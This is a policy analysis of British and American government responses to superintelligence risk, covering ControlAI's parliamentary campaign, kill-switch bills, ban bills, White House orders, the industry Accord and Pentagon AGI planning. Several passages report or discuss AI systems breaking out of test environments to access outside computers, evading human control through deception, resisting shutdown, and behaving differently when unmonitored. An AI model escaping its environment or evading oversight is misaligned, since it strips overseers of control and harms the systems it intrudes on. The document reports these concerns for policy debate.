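
The statement first reports that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority". The signatories then agree that specialised AI boosts growth and public services, but that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". Finally, the statement says that Britain can have the benefits and limit the risks by delivering the binding regulation it has promised for the most powerful systems.

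A person who thinks extinction from AI is impossible could sign the first part, because it only reports, accurately, what other people have said. Labour MPs had already stood for election on the third part. Only the claim about national and global security commits the signatory to a view of superintelligence, and it includes no date or probability, so an MP who expects superintelligence in 2200, or never, could agree with the whole statement.

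Politicians also sign things for other reasons. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, ControlAI adviser García Martínez writes that the first ten or so supporters of the campaign were the hardest to win. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing their colleagues, and MPs found it easier to join once people they trusted had done so. This is an effective way to build a coalition, but it means the later signatures depend partly on the earlier ones, so the 125 names are much weaker evidence than 125 independent judgements would be.

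Many people probably signed without being persuaded by a meeting. If all 160 meetings had been first briefings of people who did not yet support the campaign, a rate of 48.5% would give 78 signatures. The remaining signatories, more than 40 of them, probably signed by email or before their briefing began. The politicians who agreed to a meeting were probably more open to the subject than their colleagues, so ControlAI could not expect to persuade half of Parliament by meeting every member. About 7% of MPs had signed.

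García Martínez recalls that when ControlAI first showed its statement to staffers and MPs, they told her nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". More than a hundred politicians from several parties went on to sign it, so at the very least, many of them no longer think the word makes them look foolish.

lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters in official disclosures covering the last quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025. The science ministry held 314 of them. ControlAI had about one meeting with a minister in the same period. In the science ministry's meetings about AI, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1, and Google and DeepMind had 37 meetings, compared with 28 for everyone outside the industry.

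These figures come from the same two authors, who acknowledge that they are comparing access to ministers with briefings of backbenchers, and that meeting companies is part of a minister's job. Some of those meetings may have been about safety, since AISI tests models under voluntary agreements and needs the companies' cooperation. The count shows whose arguments ministers hear most often, which is a reason to expect them to give growth more weight, but it doesn't show that the meetings changed any minister's mind.

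People also move between the two sides. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to Narayan, the chair of the House of Commons science committee objected that Clifford had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. She called this "a clear conflict of interest".

### The Lords debate a moratorium

In January 2026 the House of Lords debated the dangers of advanced AI twice. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026) records one peer asking the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence "poses an extinction threat to humanity", to prevent its development in Britain and to champion an international ban. Three weeks later Lord Hunt asked ministers what plans they had to propose an international moratorium.

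The peers who spoke in the second debate mostly agreed about the danger but disagreed about whether a moratorium could work, as the extracts in lovkush, *A pause on superintelligent AI?*, show. Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister, thought a moratorium impossible while Donald Trump was in the White House. Lord Tarassenko, an engineer who had talked to colleagues at AISI, thought it unenforceable. Lord Clement-Jones replied by citing the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which countries agreed to phase out ozone-damaging chemicals despite the Cold War. The comparison is encouraging, but substitutes for those chemicals were on the way, and their makers stood to profit. Nobody has a substitute for superintelligence that would give its developers what they hope to gain.

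Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026) records a better British precedent. Mary Warnock's committee on embryo research proposed a 14-day limit on experiments long before scientists could keep embryos alive that long. The rule helped set a standard for other countries, and researchers accepted it partly because it did not yet restrict their work. A limit on superintelligence would be easiest to agree on before anyone is close to building one, which is a reason to act quickly.

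Lord Strasburger supported a moratorium, telling the House that a majority of AI researchers in a 2022 survey gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. In the later and larger survey that Bengio cites, a majority did so only under the wording of the question most favourable to Strasburger's claim. His broader point doesn't depend on the survey result, since he also said that even a 1% risk would be unthinkable in aviation.

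Tarassenko made the most practical proposal, a consultation on regulating AGI and on giving AISI a basis in law so that it could compel companies to open their models for testing. He expected the next generation of frontier models to reach some form of AGI.

The minister announced neither. She told peers that one of AISI's priorities was to track capabilities that would help AI "to evade human control", and that it shared evidence of the most serious risks with the Home Office and the National Cyber Security Centre. She then turned to a £500 million fund for British AI companies, five zones for data centres and training in AI skills, and argued that being competitive in AI "will keep us safest of all". As lovkush points out, she did not directly mention superintelligence or catastrophic risk. Her argument makes sense for risks such as dependence on foreign suppliers, but it is much weaker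 for loss of control, because a competitive British developer would be another company that could lose control of its AI.

### A power to switch AI off

On 18 March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed ControlAI's statement, tabled an amendment, known as NC12, to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI helped draft it, and lgonza lists 11 co-sponsors from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru.

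NC12 would let a minister order data centres to close or AI systems to stop running during an "AI security or operational emergency". The emergency would have to be reasonably likely to cause large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The minister would also have to write a report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes NC12's definition of superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability".

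The power would help most with a system running on British machines that had not yet copied itself elsewhere. A minister in London can't switch off servers in Virginia, and an AI system that had escaped human control would probably have copied itself out of the data centre before anyone signed the order. Sobel himself says the power has limits. It would still be useful in the more likely case of a misbehaving agent that its owner can't or won't stop.

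By July MPs had not added NC12 to the bill. In Politics Home's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel urged the Lords to take it up in the autumn. The government still intends to pass the bill, but the amendment Burnham promised on 30 November is about reviewing whether the new cyber rules should cover government services. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including a "power to stop", a legal right of access to models, independent checks of companies' safety claims and mandatory reporting of incidents. Burnham's guardrails overlap with several of these but don't include a power to stop.

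### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

On 8 September 2026, Sobel introduced a more ambitious bill, which would ban superintelligence in Britain and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. ControlAI drafted it with Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, Sobel told the Commons that superintelligence would not be a tool but "an entity in its own right", able to replicate itself and resist attempts to shut it down. He has also quoted Geoffrey Irving, until recently AISI's chief scientist, who said that the best plan is not to build superintelligent AI yet.

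ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft from before the bill's introduction, defines an AI system as superintelligent if it can seriously damage national security because of its capabilities to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This definition makes no comparison with human intelligence. Sanders and Casar's American bill relies mainly on a comparison with human cognitive performance, which could cover a very clever but harmless system. The British definition avoids that problem, but it might cover a specialised hacking system that could paralyse the police's computers, even if the system could do nothing else.

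Waiting until a superintelligence exists to prosecute its makers would be unsafe, so the draft also covers three kinds of precursor. Computing power is a precursor resource, and large suppliers would have to record who uses it and for what. The precursor skills are the abilities to carry out cyberattacks, manipulate people, acquire money, and develop dangerous technology such as biological weapons, all without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving their models in these skills. The draft bans one "accelerant" outright, namely automated AI research and development in which AI sets its own agenda or methods and no person approves each important stage.

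An individual who intentionally or recklessly develops a superintelligence could face life in prison. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and courts would have to order the model destroyed in most cases. A developer's hope of benefiting humanity would not be a defence.

These rules would affect work already under way, because companies now use AI to build their next models, as AISI told Burnham. Whether a London laboratory broke the law would depend on how closely its staff approved each stage of the research. This gives companies a reason to keep people involved, but also to treat approval as a formality. The draft also binds the state, so an intelligence agency could break the law by training an autonomous hacking tool. The penalty for ignoring the precautions mistakenly refers to a subsection about the minister's duty to review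 them.

On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill and use the G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that they included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. Fewer people signed this request than ControlAI's earlier statement, but it is better evidence of what the signatories believe, because they asked their prime minister for a particular law with criminal penalties.

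On the day the bill was introduced, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers already opposed the bill but were "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security.

Without the government's support, the bill has very little chance of becoming law. Sobel introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a short speech proposing a new law but doesn't guarantee time for a later debate. Parliament had scheduled the next stage, a second reading, for Friday 13 November. On such Fridays, a single shout of "Object" is enough to stop a bill that MPs haven't had time to debate. Westminster Brief records MPs shouting it at one bill after another on a Friday in 2025, including the Climate and Nature Bill. By lgonza's count, that bill's campaigners had won the support of 192 MPs and 54 peers since 2020, well over twice as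 many as have signed ControlAI's statement at Westminster.

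## The White House and the Pentagon

Most of the companies trying to build superintelligence are American, so a British ban would not cover them. The US president has far more power over them, and the White House has been publishing its views on AGI for a decade.

### From Obama to Biden

In October 2016, Barack Obama's White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, written by a committee of officials. The report used the term "General AI" for what most people now call AGI, and described the fear that such machines could improve themselves until people lost control of them. The officials agreed with what they took to be the consensus of industry experts, that General AI was at least decades away, and concluded that it should have little influence on current policy. They thought the best preparation was to fix the problems of existing systems, while paying for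 long-term research and watching for milestones.

The committee mentioned AGI by name, described a terrible outcome and gave a rough date, which is more than most later documents do. But its plan depended on that date, because officials can reasonably wait for milestones if they think they have decades. The committee didn't say what they should do if the milestones came early.

Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 didn't mention AGI, but it covered models that could seriously threaten security, for instance by helping amateurs make biological weapons or by evading human control through deception. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to require developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. California later adopted the same threshold. Obama's officials had used the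 term "General AI" but imposed no legal duty because of the danger, so use of the term is a poor measure of how seriously each administration took it.

Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls Biden's AI policies "overreaching and harmful".

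### The race in America's AI Action Plan

Trump's main AI strategy, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, came out in July 2025. It doesn't discuss AGI, superintelligence or extinction.

America's AI Action Plan warns of catastrophic misuse, saying that the most powerful systems might soon create new risks in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons. It calls for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute, to test frontier models for these dangers. It would also require federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. The DNA proposal is probably the plan's best protection against mass death, because it would help whether or not the attacker had used AI. The plan doesn't estimate the probability of any of these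 disasters or give a more specific date than "soon".

America's AI Action Plan addresses loss of control only indirectly. It acknowledges that experts often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, and that this makes AI hard to use in defence, where lives are at stake. It proposes a research programme on interpreting and controlling AI, led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The stated concern is that commanders couldn't rely on an AI system, not that the system might escape their control. The research would help with both problems, so a government that has never accepted the second concern may still fund some of the work on it.

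The White House's AI Action Plan presents falling behind China and other rivals as the main danger. GovCIO's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* reports that the plan describes winning the AI race as an economic and national security imperative. In the plan's introduction, which Chiang reproduces online, Trump wrote that America must have "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance.

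People who mainly fear a Chinese victory will want American laboratories to go faster, not slow down as those who mainly fear losing control of AI would prefer. A lead over China could address both fears if the United States used some of it to work on safety, but the plan describes no circumstances in which American companies should slow down.

In *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan*, Kelly and Martin argue that the plan increases the risk from AGI. They see a "non-trivial possibility" of an existential threat, so they think the precautionary principle requires governments to adopt global rules for frontier research now. The principle is less decisive than they suggest, because Trump's advisers could also invoke it against the possibility that China gets AGI first. To choose between the two precautions, officials would need some idea of which disaster is more likely, which the plan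 does not provide.

The plan assigns most of its proposals to named agencies, so those proposals count as planning commitments under the definition used here. Few have deadlines, and none is a plan for AGI.

### The Accord on Super Intelligence

The administration moved closer to oversight in June 2026, when Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order prompted largely by fears of AI-enabled cyberattacks. In it, he acknowledged that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". The order asks companies to give the government access to advanced models about a month before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft had asked for 90 days.

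The government then kept its framework for reviewing models confidential. In September a group of advocacy organisations used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask Trump to publish it. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers look for signs of misalignment or only for hacking skills.

AI companies' agents then broke into outside systems in a series of incidents. On 29 September, Trump gathered the industry's leaders at the White House to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Accord is one page long and calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). It also refers vaguely to future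 "laws or regulations". Trump called it "morally binding", which suggests that it is not legally enforceable. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

The people in the room disagreed about what they had signed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the Accord "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu adds that Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have legal reasons to disclose every risk they can think of, so the warning doesn't show how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is. Still, Trump was relying on the company to police a technology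 whose dangers it had warned investors about.

The Accord had no deadlines until officials met the six companies again on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that came out of that meeting. They appear below with the government's other measures.

| Measure | Who has to act | Date | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| June order on advanced AI | Agencies; companies provide early access | About a month before a model's release | Binds agencies; voluntary for companies |
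| Order adopting "Super Intelligence" | Federal agencies | Signed 29 September 2026 | Binds agencies only |
| Accord: internal safety team, external auditor, roadmap for technical controls | Six companies | 31 December 2026 | Voluntary |
| Accord: minimum internal standards for those controls | Six companies | 31 January 2027 | Voluntary |
| Accord: board committee reviews compliance | Six companies | 31 January 2027 | Voluntary, and only an aim |
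| Pentagon steering committee on advanced AI | Secretary and deputy secretary of defense | Set up by 1 April 2026; report by 31 January 2027 | Act of Congress |

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on December 31, months before anyone examined a model. The standards are also internal, so six companies could adopt six different minimums. A company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor might break laws against deceiving customers or investors, but those laws would not penalize it for failing to get an audit.

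The December statement describes a mild form of misaligned behaviour. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House as wanting controls that "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas", so that models don't enter computer systems "in unexpected ways". The Action Plan had mostly treated unpredictable AI as an obstacle to using it.

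The same shift appears in the work of the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that at its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's council of science advisers. The study covers "model control and accountability", cybersecurity and biosecurity. The task force has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to answer its questions. It is also meant to prevent "overregulation", according to *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), an AFP report in the Deccan Chronicle.

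No federal measure in the table requires a company to make its models safer. State laws such as California's come closer to doing so. In December 2025, Trump signed an order against such laws, which the White House called a costly and inconsistent patchwork.

### What the new name means

On the day of the Accord, Trump also signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", except in statutes.

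The order defines superintelligence very broadly. It applies the name to everything the US Code already calls artificial intelligence, as Giella (2026) quotes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. That includes any machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for goals that people have set, such as a spam filter. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name* that the order left existing legal definitions alone. However, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that it gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a new one, a deadline that passed on 28 November.

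The order's stated reasons are also optimistic, and include the "limitless opportunities" the technology creates and its power to amplify human ingenuity. Trump came closer to mentioning a danger in early December, when he said of the technology that "sometimes it might be too super" and that people had to be a little careful. The remark gives no hint of what might go wrong, so little can be concluded from it.

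If anything, the name is weak evidence that the White House does not expect superintelligence to be dangerous. Officials who feared a machine that could overpower the government would need a word for it, and the order has given the obvious word, "superintelligence," a different meaning. An American official who wants to warn colleagues about superintelligence in the ordinary sense now has to explain first that the warning isn't about chatbots.

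The change of name has had little effect on what agencies do. The Pentagon's chief AI office became the Super Intelligence Office in November, but its mission and programmes stayed the same, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts called the term more aspirational than accurate. Giella found the old and new names side by side on government websites. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence".

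### The Pentagon and the "doom loop"

Emil Michael, a former Uber executive, is the Pentagon's chief technology officer and has led its efforts to adopt AI faster. He is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force. In September 2026 he spoke about extinction more plainly than any other senior defence official had recently.

Earlier that week Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic engineer, had written that people inside the industry believe AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". By 10 September the post's counter showed more than 150 million views. That day, Michael told a defence conference in Washington that it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop" about mass unemployment and the destruction of humanity. According to *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, he described these as "all the fears that have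 coalesced in one well-written tweet". He thought the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with the government could reduce the harms.

Michael's explanation of why people are afraid doesn't settle whether they are right to be. Some people who fear extinction may also dislike data centres, but that doesn't affect whether an AI system could escape control. His remedy also has a problem, because Coxon complained that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", and competition makes them race. A free market punishes a company that harms its own customers, but it does much less about a small chance of harm to everyone.

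Still, a viral post by one engineer isn't much evidence for a date as specific as 2030, and Michael had no duty to treat it as a forecast. He dismisses talk of AI destroying humanity, but he accepts that people could do terrible things with AI. *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in June he called the weaponisation of AI models concerning.

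Michael also had a quarrel with Anthropic, Coxon's former employer, which had demanded extra safeguards on military use of its models. The Pentagon rejected the terms as an infringement of its authority and declared the company a threat to the US supply chain. Anthropic sued in two courts. Michael said in September that the department needed to use software "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way", and that it had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers. Someone in his position might play down a warning from a former Anthropic engineer, whatever he thought of it privately.

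In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, lists testing and evaluation among the possible barriers to adopting AI, and says the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks". He gave a special team the power to waive requirements that aren't in statute. Much military testing is slow, and soldiers can die for lack of a tool as well as from using a faulty one. But testing is also how the Pentagon would discover that a model behaves differently when its inputs suggest it isn't being monitored.

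The Pentagon's office for the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to congressional auditors' findings reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Hegseth and Michael don't speak for everyone, military or civilian, however. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a survey in which nearly half of the respondents had served in the department, and dozens of them put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10% or more.

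### A committee to plan for AGI

Congress had already ordered the Pentagon to think about AGI. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill for an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" (U.S. Senate, 2025). By December, when the two chambers had agreed on that year's defence act, the proposed committee had become the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. Its duties still included AGI, as the headline of DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reflects.

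The statute, reproduced in AGORA, requires the committee to write a "proactive policy" for adopting and governing systems more advanced than any that exist, and for reducing their risks. The committee must study which technologies could lead to AGI, including AI agents, new kinds of chip and computers modelled on the brain. It must assess whether America's adversaries are pursuing AGI, how to defend against their use of it, and how such systems would affect commanders in the field. It must also produce a strategy with ethical and technical guardrails, an estimate of the money and people needed, and measurable goals.

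This goes well beyond a request for a discussion paper, because a cost estimate lets the department budget for the work and measurable goals would let Congress check whether it was done.

The membership is very senior. Its co-chairs are Hegseth's deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the group of the country's most senior officers. The second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau are also members. So are the department's comptroller, its chief AI officer, the under secretaries for acquisition and intelligence, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. People at this level can move money and staff, but they are very busy. The statute doesn't reserve a place for anyone who studies AI safety, although the secretary may add representatives from the department and its innovation centres.

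Little of the mandate concerns loss of control. The committee must consider guardrails that keep "appropriate human decision making", but only "to the extent practical", and must assess people's ability to override AI. An override works well on a system that makes mistakes, but the statute doesn't require the committee to assess whether it would work on one that resists being switched off. Most of the threats the statute specifies come from foreign adversaries, as in the Action Plan.

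Congress did not define AGI in the statute. Lawfare takes the term to mean AI that could automate most jobs that require human thinking, but the committee could choose a definition that makes AGI far off or one that covers systems the department already uses. Congress asked for forecasts over "multiple time horizons" but gave no dates or probabilities, so the committee would have to supply them.

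Hegseth had to establish the committee by 1 April 2026. If he did, it should have met at least twice by now. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced the committee's creation, and had published no findings from it by early December. This silence is weaker evidence of neglect than it may seem, because the statute doesn't require the department to announce meetings, and the public is entitled to see only the unclassified part of the final report. Defence officials planning for an adversary's AGI would also have ordinary reasons for secrecy.

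On paper, the United States has a better planning commitment for AGI than Britain had in 2021, because it names officials, imposes a legal duty and sets a deadline. But the commitment came from Congress, so it shows what some legislators believed, not what the Pentagon does. The section of the law provides no money and no penalty for missing a deadline. If the deputy secretary sends no report, members of Congress can complain and call witnesses.

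## The United States Congress

Congress had been hearing testimony about advanced AI for more than two years before it ordered the Pentagon to plan for AGI. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate subcommittee. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out a sentence Altman had once written that called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, though Altman had been writing about extinction.

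Later that year Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed that a federal agency license and audit advanced models. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine private forums on AI, including one on "doomsday scenarios". A bipartisan policy road map followed in May 2024. According to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say*, the road map and its supporting material mentioned existential risk only once, in a remark that some participants in one forum were "quite concerned" about severe harm while others were more optimistic. Schumer left the legislation to the ordinary committees.

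In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a framework for extreme risks from AI. A federal body would oversee only the largest models, to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. These are mainly dangers of misuse, so the framework did little to address loss of control. Romney doubted that it would pass that year, "because we move as slow as molasses". King also co-sponsored a bill, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, whose short title was the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act. Its sponsors evidently thought that a safety office would win more support if they presented it as a way to preserve America's lead in AI.

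In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to acquire AGI. Romney's group had wanted the government to check the most capable models before they could do harm, but the commissioners wanted it to fund a far more capable one because they thought the worst outcome was China building it first. The Americans continued the original Manhattan Project after Allied investigators learned in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, which makes it an awkward precedent for anyone who hopes to slow down once the rival has fallen behind.

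For the next year and a half, most members who spoke about AGI sounded like the commissioners. The opening remarks at a June 2025 hearing of the House Select Committee on China compared AI to the Cold War and described a choice between "freedom or digital tyranny" (U.S. Congress, 2025). *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* (Fox Business) quotes Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the committee's top Democrat, as saying that China was "making an all-out push to dominate AGI" and that "we cannot let this happen". Zach Nunn, a Republican, called AI "the Manhattan Project of our generation". As late as June 2026, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reported support from both parties at another hearing for keeping America's lead.

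A few members continued to write bills about AI systems themselves. Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would set up a federal programme to assess advanced systems. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, these include systems that match or exceed human cognition in most domains and might modify themselves to escape human control. Legisletter records no floor debate on the bill. The Senate bill for a Pentagon steering committee on AGI, which congress.wiki reproduces, defined AGI as systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive work. Congress established the committee in law that December but left out the definition.

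### The kill switch bill

In July and August 2026, AI systems from several developers broke out of their test environments and accessed outside computers. OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible for the best-known case. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cites the incident as proof that the danger "is no longer theoretical".

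However, Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the posted draft of the bill is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. Lieu, who has a degree in computer science, had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction in 2023. He had also seen the Commerce Department use an export law to shut down two Anthropic models because of their hacking abilities. In an opinion article, Lieu complained that officials had "no graduated options" between doing nothing and a shutdown that affected the whole world. He added that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure", which is the best argument for his bill and would hold even if no AI system had ever misbehaved.

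Under the bill, developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. They would also have to report incidents and preserve the records. The secretary of homeland security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, could order a slowdown or, in the worst cases, a full shutdown. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) lists loss of control among the emergencies that would justify an order. A company without a working kill switch could face penalties of up to $2 million a day, and one that ignored an order could face up to $20 million a day.

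The larger fine would be $7.3 billion a year, enough to deter most companies from defying the government for long. But three weeks of defiance would cost at most $420 million, which a developer might pay if it believed it was three weeks from superintelligence. The requirement to build the switch in advance probably matters more than the fines, because an order could come too late, as it could under the British kill switch amendment. Unlike that amendment, the American bill would apply to most of the leading developers in their home country.

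The bill's supporters want different things from it. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said that "brakes are the reason cars go fast" and expected the bill to help American AI accelerate. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, the group behind the British ban bill, welcomed the American bill but said that the risk of extinction needed more work. The sponsors also cited a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability, though few people would say they opposed one if asked.

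The incidents made Lieu more impatient. On 6 August he told CNBC that unauthorised hacks by AI models meant the bill had to pass before the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). A week later Ro Khanna, who had succeeded Krishnamoorthi as the top Democrat on the China committee, wrote to the commerce secretary because the federal centre that tests frontier models had no permanent director. He also complained that the centre had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

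### Coxon's warning

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months and gave up his equity. On 8 September, he posted the warning that the Pentagon's technology chief mocked two days later. Current employees then publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist, said Coxon was right and wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Samuel Marks, a colleague, wrote that humans could go extinct in the next few years.

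Coxon's sacrifice makes it hard to dismiss the post as marketing, but four months is a short time to learn what a company's researchers think. Hubinger and Marks are better sources on their views. None of the three gave a probability in these statements.

*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that within three days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. Reuters' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) found that the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings from AI company staff and included lawmakers who seldom take a strong position on AI. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session of Congress. Lieu promoted the kill switch, and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to ban superintelligence. Nathaniel Moran wrote that Congress "cannot ignore the realities of AI" but that "we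 need AI to flourish", and asked for deliberate and prudent policymaking. He had already co-sponsored a bill to let the government switch AI off, so his caution was about going further.

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI. Lieu had privately suggested the same to Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, who had not decided. Some members disliked the idea because a new panel might take work from existing committees, but most of Solender's sources thought it had wide support.

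A member can support a select committee without being worried. One Democrat, the ranking member of a House or Senate committee, told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their credibility. This lawmaker still wanted the select committee because it would save their own staff from having to learn about AI.

The House leadership did very little. Members had four days left in session before a six-week recess and the election, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time for a narrow bill on data centres. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, described Johnson's attitude as "don't care". The Senate's Republican leaders were more active. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said he was working on a bill about "catastrophic risks" with John Thune, the majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Thune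 had told Reuters in late July, well before Coxon's post, that he had been working on the legislation "for quite a while". He did not say when the public would see it.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, who leads the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) and unveiled it on 23 September. Axios described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill would cover human-level AI as well as systems able to disempower humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans to the department before starting work and get its approval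 before release.

The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying an AI system with even one of six "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The traits include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the ability to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying the system's own functions.

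In the Reason article, Del Schlangen objects that this would outlaw AI that companies already use. The sponsors' announcement supports his objection, since they wrote that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. Taken literally, the word "possess" might also cover a university that had downloaded a capable open model. A laboratory could comply with the British bill by keeping people involved in its research, but that would not satisfy the American bill, whose test depends on what a system can do.

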